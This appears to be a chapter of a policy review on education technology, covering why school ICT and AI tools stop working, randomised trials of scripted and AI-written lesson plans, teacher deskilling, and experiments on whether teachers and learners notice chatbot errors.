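From 2008, the US aid agency USAID funded Girls Improved Learning Outcomes, a project that supplied more than 2,200 desktops and laptops to 166 schools in Upper Egypt, the country's south. Pouezevara, Mekhael and Darcy (2014), in *Planning and Evaluating ICT in Education Programs*, studied the schools in 2012, a year after direct support to them had ended. They phoned all 166 schools and interviewed groups of staff, managers and board members at 53. In the phone calls, 156 schools (94%) reported fully working equipment.

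That is a far better result than Heeks's percentages would suggest, but there are good reasons to discount it. All three researchers had worked on the project. Their interviews left out 15 schools that had lost their trained maintenance staff or did not answer the phone, presumably the schools where things were most likely to have gone wrong. The computers were also less than two years old and still under a three-year warranty. Pouezevara and colleagues acknowledge the first two limits, and add that the schools they visited were too alike to show why some projects last and others don't.

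They judged the project on four dimensions of sustainability: technological, individual and social, economic, and political. The details under each explain quite well why so many other projects stop.

The technological dimension is largely about repairs. Fifty-one schools said that before the project they had to report a broken computer to government offices and wait. The project trained at least two people in each school to fix simple faults and call the warranty company about others. The company received only six calls in 2011. Warranties run out, though, and the researchers collected estimates of maintenance costs ranging from 15% to 50% of the purchase price. In a Jordanian schools programme, running costs took about 47% of the total budget.

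Staff turnover is another problem, and it falls under the individual and social dimension. Schools in Egypt often lose trained teachers to transfers, so the education ministry issued a decree against moving staff the project had trained, a protection few pilots can count on. Turnover among these staff was only about 10%, yet at least 11 schools had no trained staff left by the time of the phone calls.

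After using the internet, 96% of school managers and board members called it critical, but only 43% said that next year's budget had a line for it. The project had negotiated a price of $20 to $22 a month. Schools reported raising an average of $1,183 each to prepare their buildings for the computers, or roughly $800 excluding one extreme case. Even the lower sum would pay for three years of internet. The schools' figures are unverified, and some of the contributions were in kind, but they suggest that poverty was not the whole obstacle. It is easier to raise money once for a new computer room than every month for a connection, and a public school has to fit the connection into a budget cycle that may take a year or more to change.

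The political dimension concerns who owns the project once the foreign staff have gone. The project worked through the ministry's own technology offices and had them deliver some of the training, but it didn't give them any computers, so their staff couldn't practise and became somewhat resentful. Local ownership can also go wrong if it rests on one person. In a wireless networking project in Nepal that Nzuza and Siebörger reviewed, a respected local champion had too much influence and became preoccupied with the infrastructure.

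Donors make the problem worse by funding so many pilots. *A Synthesis of the Causes of ICT4D Projects' Pilotitis* (Prinsloo and Adebesin, 2023) reviews 25 papers on "pilotitis", the field's term for short-lived projects that never grow. It recommends long-term financing and government involvement, among other remedies. Mika Välitalo, a reader commenting on ICTworks' summary of the review, *ICT4D Pilotitis Causes and Remedies Framework* (2024), doubted that this was enough. Välitalo wrote that most project activities, digital or not, stop when the funding does, and that a government that took over every charity's pilot would need to keep doubling its budget. If that is right, many pilots end because a ministry sensibly declines to pay for them rather than because of bad planning.

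### Toyama's amplification thesis

The Egyptian schools had applied for their computers, and the project scored the applications, so these schools were probably more motivated than their neighbours from the start. Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist who helped found Microsoft's research laboratory in India, would expect such schools to do well with almost any technology. In *Geek Heresy* (2015), he argued that technology amplifies the abilities and intentions people already have, and does little where these are missing. People differ in whether they can get a technology, in what they can do with it, and in what they want to use it for. Giving everyone the same device removes only the first difference.

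Toyama's own evidence came largely from the laboratory's school projects, in which good software did not make up for weak teaching or an uninterested head teacher. This is one person's experience, but it carries some weight because Toyama had good reason to want the projects to work. The Peruvian laptop trial also fits the thesis, as does Google's trial of Gemini in Sierra Leone, in which stronger pupils gained more.

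The Indian trial of adaptive software is the best counter-example to Toyama's thesis. Muralidharan and colleagues found that weak and strong pupils gained about the same from it. Since the weakest pupils were learning very little in their ordinary lessons, the software helped them more in relative terms. It gave them exercises at their own level, which their teachers could not do while keeping a whole class moving. A defender of Toyama can reply that the programme also provided staffed centres and extra hours, which supplied the missing human capacity. But if every success counts as proof that the capacity was there, no trial could contradict the thesis. A fairer test is to measure capacity before a project starts and see whether the gains rise with it. On that test, the Sierra Leonean and Indian results conflict.

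If Toyama is right, a teacher who knows the subject will keep the good parts of a generated lesson and drop the wrong ones, while a teacher who doesn't will teach both. The same tool would widen the difference between their classes, and better design could only partly prevent this. Under Heeks's account, better design could help more, since a developer could narrow the gap by, for example, sending the matching textbook page with each lesson.

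### South Korea's AI textbooks

South Korea has the money, devices and internet connections that poorer school systems lack, but its attempt to put AI textbooks in every school collapsed within months. The software adjusted exercises to each pupil and gave teachers data on pupils' progress. The government planned to start in March 2025 with four grades, in subjects including English and maths, and to reach all schools by 2028, according to the World Bank's *Teachers are leading an AI revolution in Korean classrooms*. The state spent over 1.2 trillion won (about £650 million) and publishers invested another 800 billion won, according to Privacy International's *AI-powered textbooks fail to make the grade in South Korea*. Lessons suffered from software glitches and factual errors, and many teachers found their workload had grown.

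South Korea's education ministry allocated $760 million over three years to prepare teachers for digital classrooms and aimed to reach all of them by 2025, according to World Education Blog's *AI textbooks to arrive in Korea* (2025). Yet in December 2024, three months before the launch, 98.5% of the 2,626 teachers who answered a union survey called the AI textbook training insufficient, the website Seoulz reported. Teachers who disliked the policy were probably more likely to respond, but a result this lopsided still suggests that the training had not yet prepared many teachers.

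In January 2025 the government dropped compulsory use and made the first year voluntary. Counts of how many schools then signed up varied. The ministry's figures for February showed 3,857 of 11,921 schools, or 32.4%, choosing a textbook or planning to, according to Asia Business Daily's *Low Adoption Rate of AI Digital Textbooks... Daegu Achieves 100%*. The same newspaper also reported a count of 17% in *Less than Half a Month Before School Starts*, and lawmakers asked the ministry to explain the source of its figure. Scroll.in later put adoption in the first semester at 37%. The counts may differ partly because some included schools that only intended to adopt.

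On 4 August 2025 South Korea's National Assembly removed the AI software's legal status as a textbook, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks* (2025). Schools could still use it as ordinary teaching material, but it no longer qualified for state funding, so they would have to pay for subscriptions themselves. Asia Business Daily's *AI Textbooks Downgraded to 'Materials'* reported a forecast of 2% to 3% adoption for the next semester, and Scroll.in confirms that adoption fell from its first-semester level.

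Adoption of South Korea's AI textbooks seems to have depended heavily on politics. In Daegu, where the conservative president Yoon Suk Yeol had won 75% of the vote, 98% of schools used an AI textbook in at least one subject. In liberal Sejong the figure was 8%, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *South Korea slows down AI education*. Differences in software quality can hardly explain a gap that size. Yoon, who had championed the project, lost office in April 2025, and the next president had promised during the campaign to reverse the policy. The episode is therefore poor evidence on whether AI textbooks help pupils, but it suggests that a tool can lose its funding for reasons unrelated to its quality, even after a national launch.

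### What it takes to keep an AI content tool working

Unlike a school laptop, which is bought once and then needs repairs, a chatbot on a teacher's own phone needs no technician, but somebody has to pay for every request. AI suppliers usually charge by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word, so a tool costs more to run as its use grows.

Suppose 20,000 teachers each send ten requests a week for a 36-week school year, or 7.2 million in all. At a hypothetical price of a tenth of a US cent per request, the yearly bill is $7,200. At two cents, which might be the price for a stronger model that reads textbook pages before it answers, it is $144,000. A ministry could probably afford either sum, and staff who review lessons and answer teachers' questions may well cost more. But the fee needs a budget line, as the Egyptian internet connections did, and the supplier may want payment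 in dollars.

Such bills already trouble richer institutions. *대학가 AI 토큰 비용 골치…비용 효율 높이는 활용체계 절실* (손, 2026), an article in a South Korean technology newspaper, describes universities struggling with token costs and a worry that the money flows to foreign companies. One proposal is to stop using the most powerful foreign models for simple searches. An operator of a school tool would be tempted to do the same, but a cheaper model might give teachers more wrong answers.

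Suppliers retire old versions of their models on their own timetable, so a ministry that is happy with a tool cannot count on it staying the same. Google replaced the model in the Sierra Leonean trial after six weeks, and developers need to test a tool again after such a change. A tool built on an open model, whose files anyone can download, avoids forced replacement, but then somebody has to manage the computers it runs on.

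Content tools also depend on the app that delivers them. In January 2026, Meta's new terms for WhatsApp barred general-purpose AI chatbots from the app's business service, and OpenAI and Microsoft withdrew ChatGPT and Copilot from WhatsApp. Meta still let companies use AI to serve their own customers, so the rule was not aimed at teaching tools. But it shows how quickly a foreign company can cut off a school system's access to an app it uses to reach teachers.

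It is easy to forget that AI content tools need updating when textbooks change. Shiksha copilot, the lesson-planning tool in Karnataka, draws on passages from the state's textbooks. When the state revises a book, somebody has to scan the new edition, replace the old passages and review the stored lesson plans again. If nobody does, the tool will keep producing well-presented lessons for the old syllabus.

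The people who do this work are usually employed by a supplier, and a ministry can lose them quickly. South Korean education companies laid off developers and cut back on hiring and new investment after the AI textbooks lost their status, according to 박 (2026), in *AI교육 외치는 정부, 에듀테크는 푸대접*, from the same newspaper. Unless its contract covers these risks, a ministry may have nobody left to correct a known error, or no right to the lesson plans and textbook passages.

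When a tool shuts down, teachers notice and go back to planning lessons themselves, perhaps with less practice than before. UNICEF's count of failed platforms also includes those that stayed online with old content, which may be worse for correctness. An abandoned chatbot can keep answering as fluently as ever for as long as somebody pays the usage fees.

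## Trials of ready-made lessons and AI-written lessons for teachers

Governments and charities have supplied teachers with ready-made lessons for decades. Even before AI could write lessons, educators argued over whether ready-made ones help teachers or erode their skills.

### The dispute over scripted lessons

A full script goes further than a structured lesson plan by supplying the words to say. Daily Maverick's *Rethinking classroom strategies* (2025), an article by the South African head teacher Mark Potterton, describes rural teachers who were punctual and hardworking but struggled with anything unexpected, and who seemed to him to be "playing school". He cites the American academic Barbara Beatty, who concluded that scripts give new teachers structure but may stifle their growth. She also noted that teachers who had chosen intensive training followed their scripts at first and later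 changed them with confidence.

Defenders of ready-made lessons reply that, without them, teachers in many schools would not be teaching thoughtful lessons of their own. *Identifying the essential ingredients to literacy and numeracy improvement* (Piper, Simmons Zuilkowski and colleagues, 2018) describes Kenya before its early-grade reforms. In one study, fewer than 5% of first- and second-grade pupils met the government's reading benchmarks, and in 72 schools, over 80% of teachers had received no in-service training for a year and a half.

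Piper and colleagues then used a randomised trial to measure what each part of the reform added. Some schools got training and coaching for teachers, some also got a redesigned textbook for every pupil, and some got all of this plus structured lesson plans. Two of the three packages raised scores significantly, and the one with lesson plans did best. It was the most expensive package but also produced the most learning for the money. Four of the five authors worked for RTI International, the American non-profit that ran the programme, though random assignment limits how much their interest in the outcome could bias the results. A bigger limitation is that no school got lesson plans alone. The trial shows that plans add to the effect of coaching and books, but teachers who get plans from a chatbot often have neither.

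The largest gains come from a far more controlled system. *Can Education be Standardized?* (Gray-Lobe, Keats and colleagues, 2022) studied Bridge International Academies, a chain of over 400 private schools whose teachers taught from highly detailed guides on tablets. Bridge hired people with less formal education and experience than state-school teachers and paid them less. Because a scholarship programme awarded places at random, the researchers could compare similar pupils inside and outside the chain. After two years, primary pupils at Bridge were 0.89 years of schooling ahead and pre-primary pupils were 1.48 years ahead. Scores also varied less at Bridge, and the gains did not seem to come from rote memorisation.

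Gains expressed in years of schooling are hard to interpret where pupils normally learn little, but these effects are larger than those of about 99% of programmes working at scale. The effects reflect more than the guides, because Bridge teachers also worked longer hours and managers monitored them daily.

The World Bank's *A focus on improving the learning experience in the classroom* argues for combining lesson plans with training and coaching, and cites successful evaluations in Kenya, The Gambia and South Africa. It also cites a pooled analysis of 216 education programmes in low- and middle-income countries, in which structured teaching programmes raised maths scores by an average of 0.08 SD in grades 1 to 3 and 0.21 SD in grades 4 to 6.

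Teachers' guides written word for word seem to be somewhat less effective than guides that give specific but simpler instructions, according to a finding quoted by the Center for Global Development. The finding comes from a comparison of 34 guides from 19 RTI projects in 13 countries. The longest lessons, in second-grade French in Haiti, ran to 3,679 words each, and in some projects teachers struggled just to read everything. The researchers scored each guide out of 100 for how heavily it scripted the lesson. For every ten extra points, pupils' gain in reading speed was smaller by 1.4 correct words a minute, compared with an average gain of 6.1. However, scripting explained only 12% of the variation between programmes, and the newer programmes, which had shorter guides, also benefited from earlier mistakes.

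Guides that began with full scripts and later left more to the teacher tended to do well, and support for beginners should decrease in this way. Unless its developers intervene, a chatbot will write as complete a lesson in a teacher's third year as in the first week, and a 3,000-word lesson costs its operator only slightly more than a 300-word one.

Researchers also observed 27 lessons in Ethiopia, Kenya, Malawi and Uganda and assessed every change that teachers made to the guide. They judged that 59% of the changes made the lesson worse and 26% made it better. In Kenya, where teachers were comfortable with short guides, only 24% made it worse. The observers worked for the organisation that had produced the guides, so they may have been quick to treat changes as mistakes. Still, the result casts doubt on policies that rely on teachers to improve generated lessons by adapting them.

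Plans also need somebody to make sure teachers use them. An international evidence panel rates structured guides a "Good Buy", yet schools in Afghanistan left them unused, according to *Good buys bought and shelved*, an article from UKFIET, a British education and development forum. In Ghana, the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA) reports early results from a test in which head teachers, trained as coaches and helped by an app, improved the teaching in a structured lesson programme. Using head teachers could be cheaper than sending coaches from outside.

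*Participatory Teaching Improves Learning Outcomes* (2026) reports that participatory teaching improved learning in a randomised trial with 440 maths teachers and more than 25,000 pupils. According to its introduction, the trial was run because demanding methods could backfire where teachers don't know their subject well. So the case for scripts as the only realistic choice for teachers who lack training is weaker than their defenders sometimes suggest.

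### An AI assistant for teachers in Türkiye

There is much less evidence on AI-written lessons than on ready-made ones. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 800 papers on AI in schools for *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* and found strong causal evidence in only 20. They concluded that AI cut teachers' planning time without lowering lesson quality, but few of the studies measured the effects on pupils.

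*Generative AI Can Harm Teaching* (Sungu, Lira and Duckworth, June 2026) reports a ten-week trial in a chain of private schools in Türkiye in spring 2025, with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils. The researchers randomly gave some teachers an assistant built on GPT-4o and customised to the national curriculum, while the others taught as usual. According to Kirschner, in *Efficient ≠ Good*, some of the teachers with the assistant also got weekly reminders with figures on their own use of it.

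Teachers mostly used the tool to produce materials such as lecture notes, homework and exams, which were the subject of about two-thirds of conversations. Far fewer conversations dealt with pupils' misconceptions or with adapting work for different levels. The median conversation contained two prompts.

Pupils whose teachers had the assistant found their courses less enjoyable, interesting and important. Their motivation fell by 0.11 SD, enough to move a pupil from the middle of a group of 100 to about 46th from the bottom. Average exam scores did not change, but among pupils of lower-performing teachers, scores fell by 0.129 SD and confidence in their own ability fell by 0.183 SD. Pupils of stronger teachers showed no reliable sign of harm, and their scores may have risen slightly.

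Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, explains that "lower-performing" refers to teachers whose pupils had lower marks before the experiment. Such a teacher may simply have had a harder class, in which case the tool may have hurt weaker pupils rather than the pupils of weaker teachers. The exams were also too easy to separate the best pupils. When nearly everyone in a class scores close to full marks, the effect of a slightly worse lesson does not show in the scores, so harm may have shown up only where scores had room to fall.

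Barshay describes other limits of the trial. Teachers in the comparison group could use any other AI tool, so the trial compares a customised assistant with whatever teachers chose for themselves. If those teachers used ChatGPT heavily, the difference between teaching with and without AI is probably larger than the trial measured. The researchers also did not observe lessons or examine the materials, so nobody knows whether pupils of lower-performing teachers did worse because their worksheets contained mistakes or because the worksheets were correct but badly matched to the class.

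Sungu suspects that stronger teachers treat AI output as a first draft, while weaker ones use it unedited. This would explain the exam results, but the trial didn't test it. Sungu also suggests that generated material bores pupils because it lacks the teacher's own voice. This fits the fall in motivation better, since factual errors are unlikely to bore pupils. De Bruyckere (2026), in *AI Can Make Teachers More Productive. But What About The Students?*, thinks it matters more that teachers who hand over planning also stop thinking through examples and likely misunderstandings. A newer model than GPT-4o would make fewer mistakes, but teachers who relied on it for planning would still not have done the thinking they need when a pupil asks an unexpected question.

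*Verified, not generated* (2026), a paper about AI study materials at a British university, cites a trial by Otis and others that found a similar split among Kenyan entrepreneurs. An AI business mentor made low performers do worse and high performers do better, with no average effect. At Bridge, by contrast, scores became less spread out. One plausible reason is that every Bridge teacher got the same guide and daily supervision, whereas a teacher with a chatbot has to write a good request and judge the answer, which are both easier for someone who already teaches well.

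Early evidence from Colombia points the other way. IPA's *Can Artificial Intelligence Help Teachers Close Learning Gaps in Bogota?* describes a trial of Shaia, an AI tool for planning maths lessons, in 72 public schools. Halfway through, pupils in schools with Shaia got 34.8% of answers right, compared with 31.6% in the other schools, after almost equal starting scores. Pupils in the Shaia schools had improved by 0.22 to 0.46 SD more, depending on the method of analysis. IPA warns that the halfway data come from a smaller, selected sample, so the difference may well shrink in the final analysis.

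If their results hold up, the two trials may be compatible. Bogotá's maths teachers had an average of 20 years' experience and mostly held postgraduate qualifications, so they resemble the stronger Turkish teachers. Those using the tool also reported spending about as much time on planning as those without it. IPA had found at the start that pupils did better where teachers spent longer on planning, so a tool that improves plans without reducing planning time may avoid some of the harm seen in Türkiye.

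It is hard to say how far this applies to a village school in Sierra Leone. Teachers in a private Turkish chain presumably know their subjects better than most teachers in Sierra Leone, where more errors and unsuitable material might therefore reach pupils. But the lessons that AI-written ones would replace there are probably also worse. Defenders of scripted lessons in Kenya argue that a mediocre plan can do harm in a good school and still be an improvement where teachers would otherwise copy a page onto the blackboard.

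### Aila in English primary schools

Evaluators in England have looked more closely at teachers' workload. Aila is an AI lesson assistant from Oak National Academy, a government-backed provider of free teaching resources. The teacher picks a year group, subject and topic, and Aila suggests a national curriculum objective and lesson activities, which the teacher then refines. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend* reports a ten-week randomised trial in autumn 2025 involving 464 teachers of pupils aged seven to 11 in 108 schools.

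Teachers in the Aila group spent 76% as long on preparation as the comparison group, or about 2.5 hours a week against 3.3. Independent teachers judged the Aila group's resources to be no worse. The comparison group could use any AI tool except Aila, so the trial did not measure the saving against planning without AI. In an earlier trial by the same foundation, science teachers using ChatGPT spent 69% as long on planning as colleagues whom the researchers had asked to avoid AI. Teachers in the Aila trial knew which group they were in and recorded their own time in weekly diaries, so some of the measured saving may reflect optimism.

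Teachers also used Aila surprisingly little. About 81% tried it at least once, but they used it for only 7% of lessons in an average week, and less as the term went on. *Can AI give teachers their Sunday nights back?* (Hills and Henkel, 2026) attributes the entire saving of 49 minutes a week to those lessons. If a primary teacher gives 25 lessons a week, 7% is just under two, so each would have to save almost half an hour. That is believable for a lesson planned from scratch, which is what Aila is for, but teachers in England usually adapt something they already have.

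Aila helped most where teachers were new, less sure of their subject or teaching methods, or confident with technology. This does not necessarily contradict the Turkish result, because the English trial measured teachers' time and judged their resources, while the Turkish trial tested pupils. New teachers may save the most time because they hand over the most thinking, and their pupils could still learn less. The Education Endowment Foundation raises the possibility that some tools encourage teachers to offload planning completely, which could affect their expertise.

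Teachers used Aila in only 7% of lessons, so it can hardly have changed anybody's skills. Teachers in poorer school systems may use such a tool far more, because they have fewer other materials. In Karnataka, most users of Shiksha copilot produced a whole term's plans in a day. A ministry would learn little about such schools from a reassuring result among teachers in England who seldom opened the tool.

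### Three effects often called deskilling

"Deskilling" can mean that a teacher loses a skill through lack of practice, as when someone who once planned lessons well plans them badly after using generated lessons for several years.

It can also mean that a teacher never learned the skill. A new teacher who has a tool from the first day may never work out alone how to order the steps of a fractions lesson, or find out which step confuses children. The teacher's skill doesn't decline, so a study that tests the same teachers before and after would miss this.

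A teacher who can plan well may still accept the first draft because it is late on Sunday. Pupils may suffer just as much as they would if the teacher lacked the skill, but the problem may disappear when the teacher has more time or knows that a colleague will read the plan. A lost skill takes practice to recover, and a skill never learned takes training, so a ministry needs to know which of these three problems it is dealing with.

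| Trial | What researchers measured | What this can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Piper and colleagues, Kenya | Pupils' scores while teachers had lesson plans | None of the three effects |
| Gray-Lobe and colleagues, Kenya | Scores of pupils at Bridge schools | None of the three effects |
| Sungu and colleagues, Türkiye | Exam scores, motivation and use of the tool | Less effort on the day, indirectly |
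| Education Endowment Foundation, England | Planning time and quality of resources | Less effort on the day, as time spent |
| IPA, Colombia | Scores and teachers' reports of their planning | Less effort on the day, if teachers report it accurately |

Even the evidence on effort is incomplete. A teacher who spends half an hour less on a lesson may have thought less about it or only typed less. The short conversations in Türkiye suggest that teachers refined little inside the tool, but they could have reworked the results on paper.

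*How is AI Disrupting Teachers' Roles in Low- and Middle-Income Countries?* (Adam and Lester, 2026) lists the loss of professional skills among its concerns for teachers. The concern is reasonable, but none of these trials could have confirmed it, because none tested teachers after taking the tool away. Ready-made lessons could also build skill, so a fair test has to be able to detect gains as well as losses. Piper and colleagues cite evidence that guides make it easier for teachers to learn new methods, and a teacher who gives a hundred well-ordered lessons may learn how to order them.

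### Testing teachers after the tool is gone

Researchers already run such tests on pupils. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the Turkish trial of a maths chatbot, pupils who had practised with the ordinary version scored 17% lower once it was taken away than pupils who had never had it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, some with AI, and then tested everyone without AI, immediately and a week later. Students who had used the AI as a tutor kept their gains, but the gains faded for those who had it write for them, which a single test on the day would have missed.

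A trial for teachers could follow the same pattern over a longer period. Before it starts, every teacher plans a lesson from the official textbook in a fixed time, without a phone, and teaches it. Observers who don't know which group the teacher is in score the plan and the lesson. The researchers then randomly assign schools to the content tool or to ordinary planning for at least a school year. Adding schools that get a fixed set of reviewed lesson plans would help separate the effect of AI from that of any ready-made lesson. At the end, the researchers switch the tool off and repeat the unaided task straight away and again some months later. They should also test pupils on topics that teachers covered after the tool was switched off.

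The figure of interest is a difference between two changes:

effect on unaided skill = change in the tool group − change in the comparison group

The scores in this table are invented, out of 100:

| Teachers | Before | After, without the tool | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, had the tool | 70 | 64 | −6 |
| Experienced, planned as usual | 70 | 71 | +1 |
| New, had the tool | 40 | 48 | +8 |
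| New, planned as usual | 40 | 55 | +15 |

Both kinds of teacher score seven points lower than they would have without the tool. The experienced teachers have lost a skill, and testing them before and after would show it. The new teachers have improved by eight points, when they would have improved by 15 without the tool. In a project evaluation without a comparison group, their gain would look like success.

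To measure how much effort teachers put into planning, researchers could ask those who still have the tool to write two lesson plans, one as usual and one that they know a colleague will judge. If the judged plan is much better, the teachers have skill that they don't use in their usual planning.

Such a trial needs many teachers, because each teacher contributes only one planning score, however many pupils they teach. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 SD requires about 175 teachers in each group, and more after accounting for similarities between teachers in the same school. The whole Turkish trial had 193 teachers. Estimating the effect on new teachers separately would require about 350 new teachers. Adjusting for scores from before the trial would reduce these numbers.

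It may be harder to keep teachers without the official tool from using AI, because both those in the comparison schools and those who lose the tool can open a free chatbot on their phones. Observers can still ask everyone to put their phones away for the unaided task, but over the year the trial would then compare heavier and lighter use of AI. Taking a popular tool from teachers who depend on it also disadvantages them and their classes. A ministry that introduces a tool district by district, in an order decided by lottery, could avoid part of this problem by testing unaided planning in districts that already have the tool and in those still waiting for it.

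The Education Endowment Foundation's *Does guided use of Microsoft Copilot reduce the time teachers spend* describes a trial due to run in English colleges from February to May 2027. Some departments will get practical guidance on using Copilot, and the others will plan lessons as usual. The researchers intend to collect lesson materials from about half of the teachers and observe lessons in a few colleges, which should show more about what reaches the classroom than the Turkish trial could. But teachers in both groups may use AI throughout, so the trial won't measure how well they teach without it. Adding an hour of unaided planning at the start and end could help measure this at little extra cost.

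## Experiments and surveys on whether users notice errors

In the trials of AI lesson tools, nobody counted the mistakes that teachers caught. Researchers can do that only if they know where the mistakes are, so some run planted-error experiments, in which they put wrong statements into a chatbot's answers or a piece of marked work and see how many of them users notice.

### A statistics chatbot with built-in errors

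In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), Li, Song and colleagues built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and programmed it to get certain facts wrong. The 177 participants, college students and other adults, worked through practice problems and could ask the chatbot for help whenever they liked. They also had an online textbook, a search engine, and a button under every answer for reporting problems. The researchers paid a small bonus to encourage reports.

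Participants had only about a 15% chance of correctly reporting an error, according to *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a press release from Stevens Institute of Technology, the lead researcher's university. Those who met errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those whose chatbot made none. Some people probably noticed an error without reporting it, but the lower scores suggest that most believed what they read. Li and colleagues call their design quasi-experimental, which usually means that participants were not assigned to groups purely at random. Existing differences between the groups could therefore explain part of the gap, though probably not most of it.

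Many participants checked an answer only when it conflicted with something they already knew. This works for people who know the subject, but beginners may know too little to notice a conflict. Women and participants with less prior knowledge lost more marks when the chatbot made errors. People who trusted the chatbot less reported more of its errors, while non-native English speakers and people with little experience of chatbots reported fewer. The language result is a concern for countries such as Rwanda, where primary teachers must teach in English. *Teachers-in-the-Lead* (Burgess, 2026), a report for EdTech Hub, cites a 2018 study in which only 38% of the teachers likely to be affected by that policy had a working knowledge of English.

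Tiffany Li, the lead researcher, suggests that pupils use chatbots for revision, not when they are first learning a concept. That is sensible where somebody else can teach the concept first, but in a school without a science teacher, the chatbot may be the first explanation a pupil gets.

A randomised experiment with maths feedback had a more encouraging result. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) had 252 learners solve 12 problems. Three groups got AI feedback that was always correct, wrong half the time or always wrong, and a fourth group got none. Learners whose feedback was always wrong still improved more than learners without feedback. They also spent longer on the problems and were more confused, so Steinbach and colleagues suspect that they noticed the errors and thought harder. Learners who knew more maths at the start were better at recognising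 wrong feedback.

The researchers report no significant improvement for the group whose feedback was wrong half the time. Perhaps users soon notice when a tool is always wrong but place some trust in one that is often right. The experiment didn't test this explanation, but if it holds, users of a content tool that is wrong in one answer out of 30 have even less reason to be suspicious.

Whether users notice an error may also depend on the kind of error. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?*, a 2025 study of AI feedback on statistics exams, separates errors that students can easily spot from convincing but wrong explanations. The researchers expect a student who entered "0.30€" to see quickly that the answer was right, even if the feedback insists on "30 cents". They worry more about fluent explanations that teach a wrong concept without the student noticing. They did not test what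 students noticed.

Pictures are easier to check. In *When Should Teachers Control AI Generation for Mathematics Visuals?* (2026), 24 teachers used AI to make pictures for maths lessons. With the most automated method, only 11 of 90 pictures showed the right number of objects, and 17 of the teachers raised the problem themselves. Anyone who can count can find such an error without the textbook.

### Students who are asked to find the errors

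People notice errors much more often when they are asked directly whether an answer is right. In *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions* (Deutsch and Oca, 2026), 38 American engineering students judged four physics solutions by GPT-5.1, two of them wrong. The students rejected the wrong solutions in 70 of 76 judgements (92%), but they also rejected the correct ones in 16 of 76 (21%).

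These students had all taken or were taking a course in the subject, and the survey required them to judge every solution. Participants in the statistics experiment were trying to learn, and had to decide on their own to question the chatbot. A teacher who asks for a lesson plan on a school night is in much the same position as those participants, so the experiment's 15% is probably a better guide than the survey's 92% to how many errors teachers catch, although neither figure comes from teachers.

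Rejecting 21% of correct answers matters because most of a tool's answers are correct. Suppose a tool gets 3% of its answers wrong and a teacher judges 1,000 of them as well as these students did. The teacher would reject about 28 of the 30 wrong answers, but also about 204 of the 970 correct ones. Only about one in eight rejected answers would be wrong. A teacher who looked up each rejected answer would find that the tool was usually right, and might reasonably stop checking.

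Students who used AI more often were worse at judging the solutions. Those who were more confident about spotting AI errors also seemed to do worse, but that result fell just short of statistical significance, and a sample of 38 students with four questions each is too small to be conclusive. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, and correct explanations did not significantly help. The students' confidence did not reliably distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones.

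### Greek teachers and wrong marks

In the largest planted-error experiment with teachers, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's work in their own subject with a mark of 5 out of 10. A list beside the mark showed which of the pupil's five answers were correct. The fair mark was 8 for teachers who saw four correct answers and 2 for those who saw only one. The researchers randomly told teachers that the 5 came from a colleague or from an AI system, and asked each teacher for their own mark.

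This table shows the average difference between the teachers' marks and the fair mark. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be off by three points.

| Fair mark | Mark shown | Error when the 5 came from "a colleague" | Error when it came from "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 (too harsh) | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| 2 | 5 (too generous) | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

Goulas and colleagues emphasise that the error was 22% larger, a difference of 0.30 points, when a harsh mark carried the AI label. That figure adjusts for teachers' characteristics. Without that adjustment, the difference is 0.2 points, or about 14%. The label made no significant difference when the mark was generous.

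The errors in the other columns are more striking than the effect of the label. Even with the correct answers in front of them, these teachers gave marks that were 1.4 to 1.9 points out on a ten-point scale. Some may have been swayed by the 5, and some may have thought that a pupil with one right answer deserved more than 2. The experiment can't separate these explanations because every teacher saw a suggested mark. *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, the registered plan for another experiment, includes a group of teachers who see no suggestion. It would also vary the accuracy of the AI's suggestions, and so measure how often teachers accept good advice and how often they reject bad advice.

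Automation bias is excessive reliance on a machine's output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer wrong labels when a correction took extra effort, and when they viewed AI more favourably. Correcting a lesson plan in a school where four pupils share a science book takes far more effort than correcting a label in an experiment.

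*The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026), a review of research on automation, concludes that novices rely on machines too much and experts too little. The Greek results don't fit this neatly. Teachers with postgraduate degrees, those under 51 and those confident with technology deferred more to a harsh mark from AI, although the differences between groups are uncertain. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers read strictness as a sign of competence, but they also report that teachers rated the AI grader as less able than a human one whether the mark was harsh or generous, so the reason for the effect remains unclear.

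Greece is a high-income country, and the teachers studied there had an average of 20 years' experience. No one seems to have run a planted-error experiment with teachers or pupils in a low-income country.

### What theTeacher.AI's users asked, and who rated the answers

The closest evidence from a low-income country comes from theTeacher.AI, the WhatsApp chatbot in Sierra Leone. Björkegren and colleagues analysed 40,350 queries that 469 teachers and head teachers sent it over 17 months, but planted no errors in it. About 69% of queries asked for facts or explanations of concepts, and only 11% for help with lesson plans or tests. People often ask for a fact because they don't know it, so teachers are badly placed to notice mistakes in the chatbot's most common use. Only 19% of surveyed teachers had a bachelor's degree.

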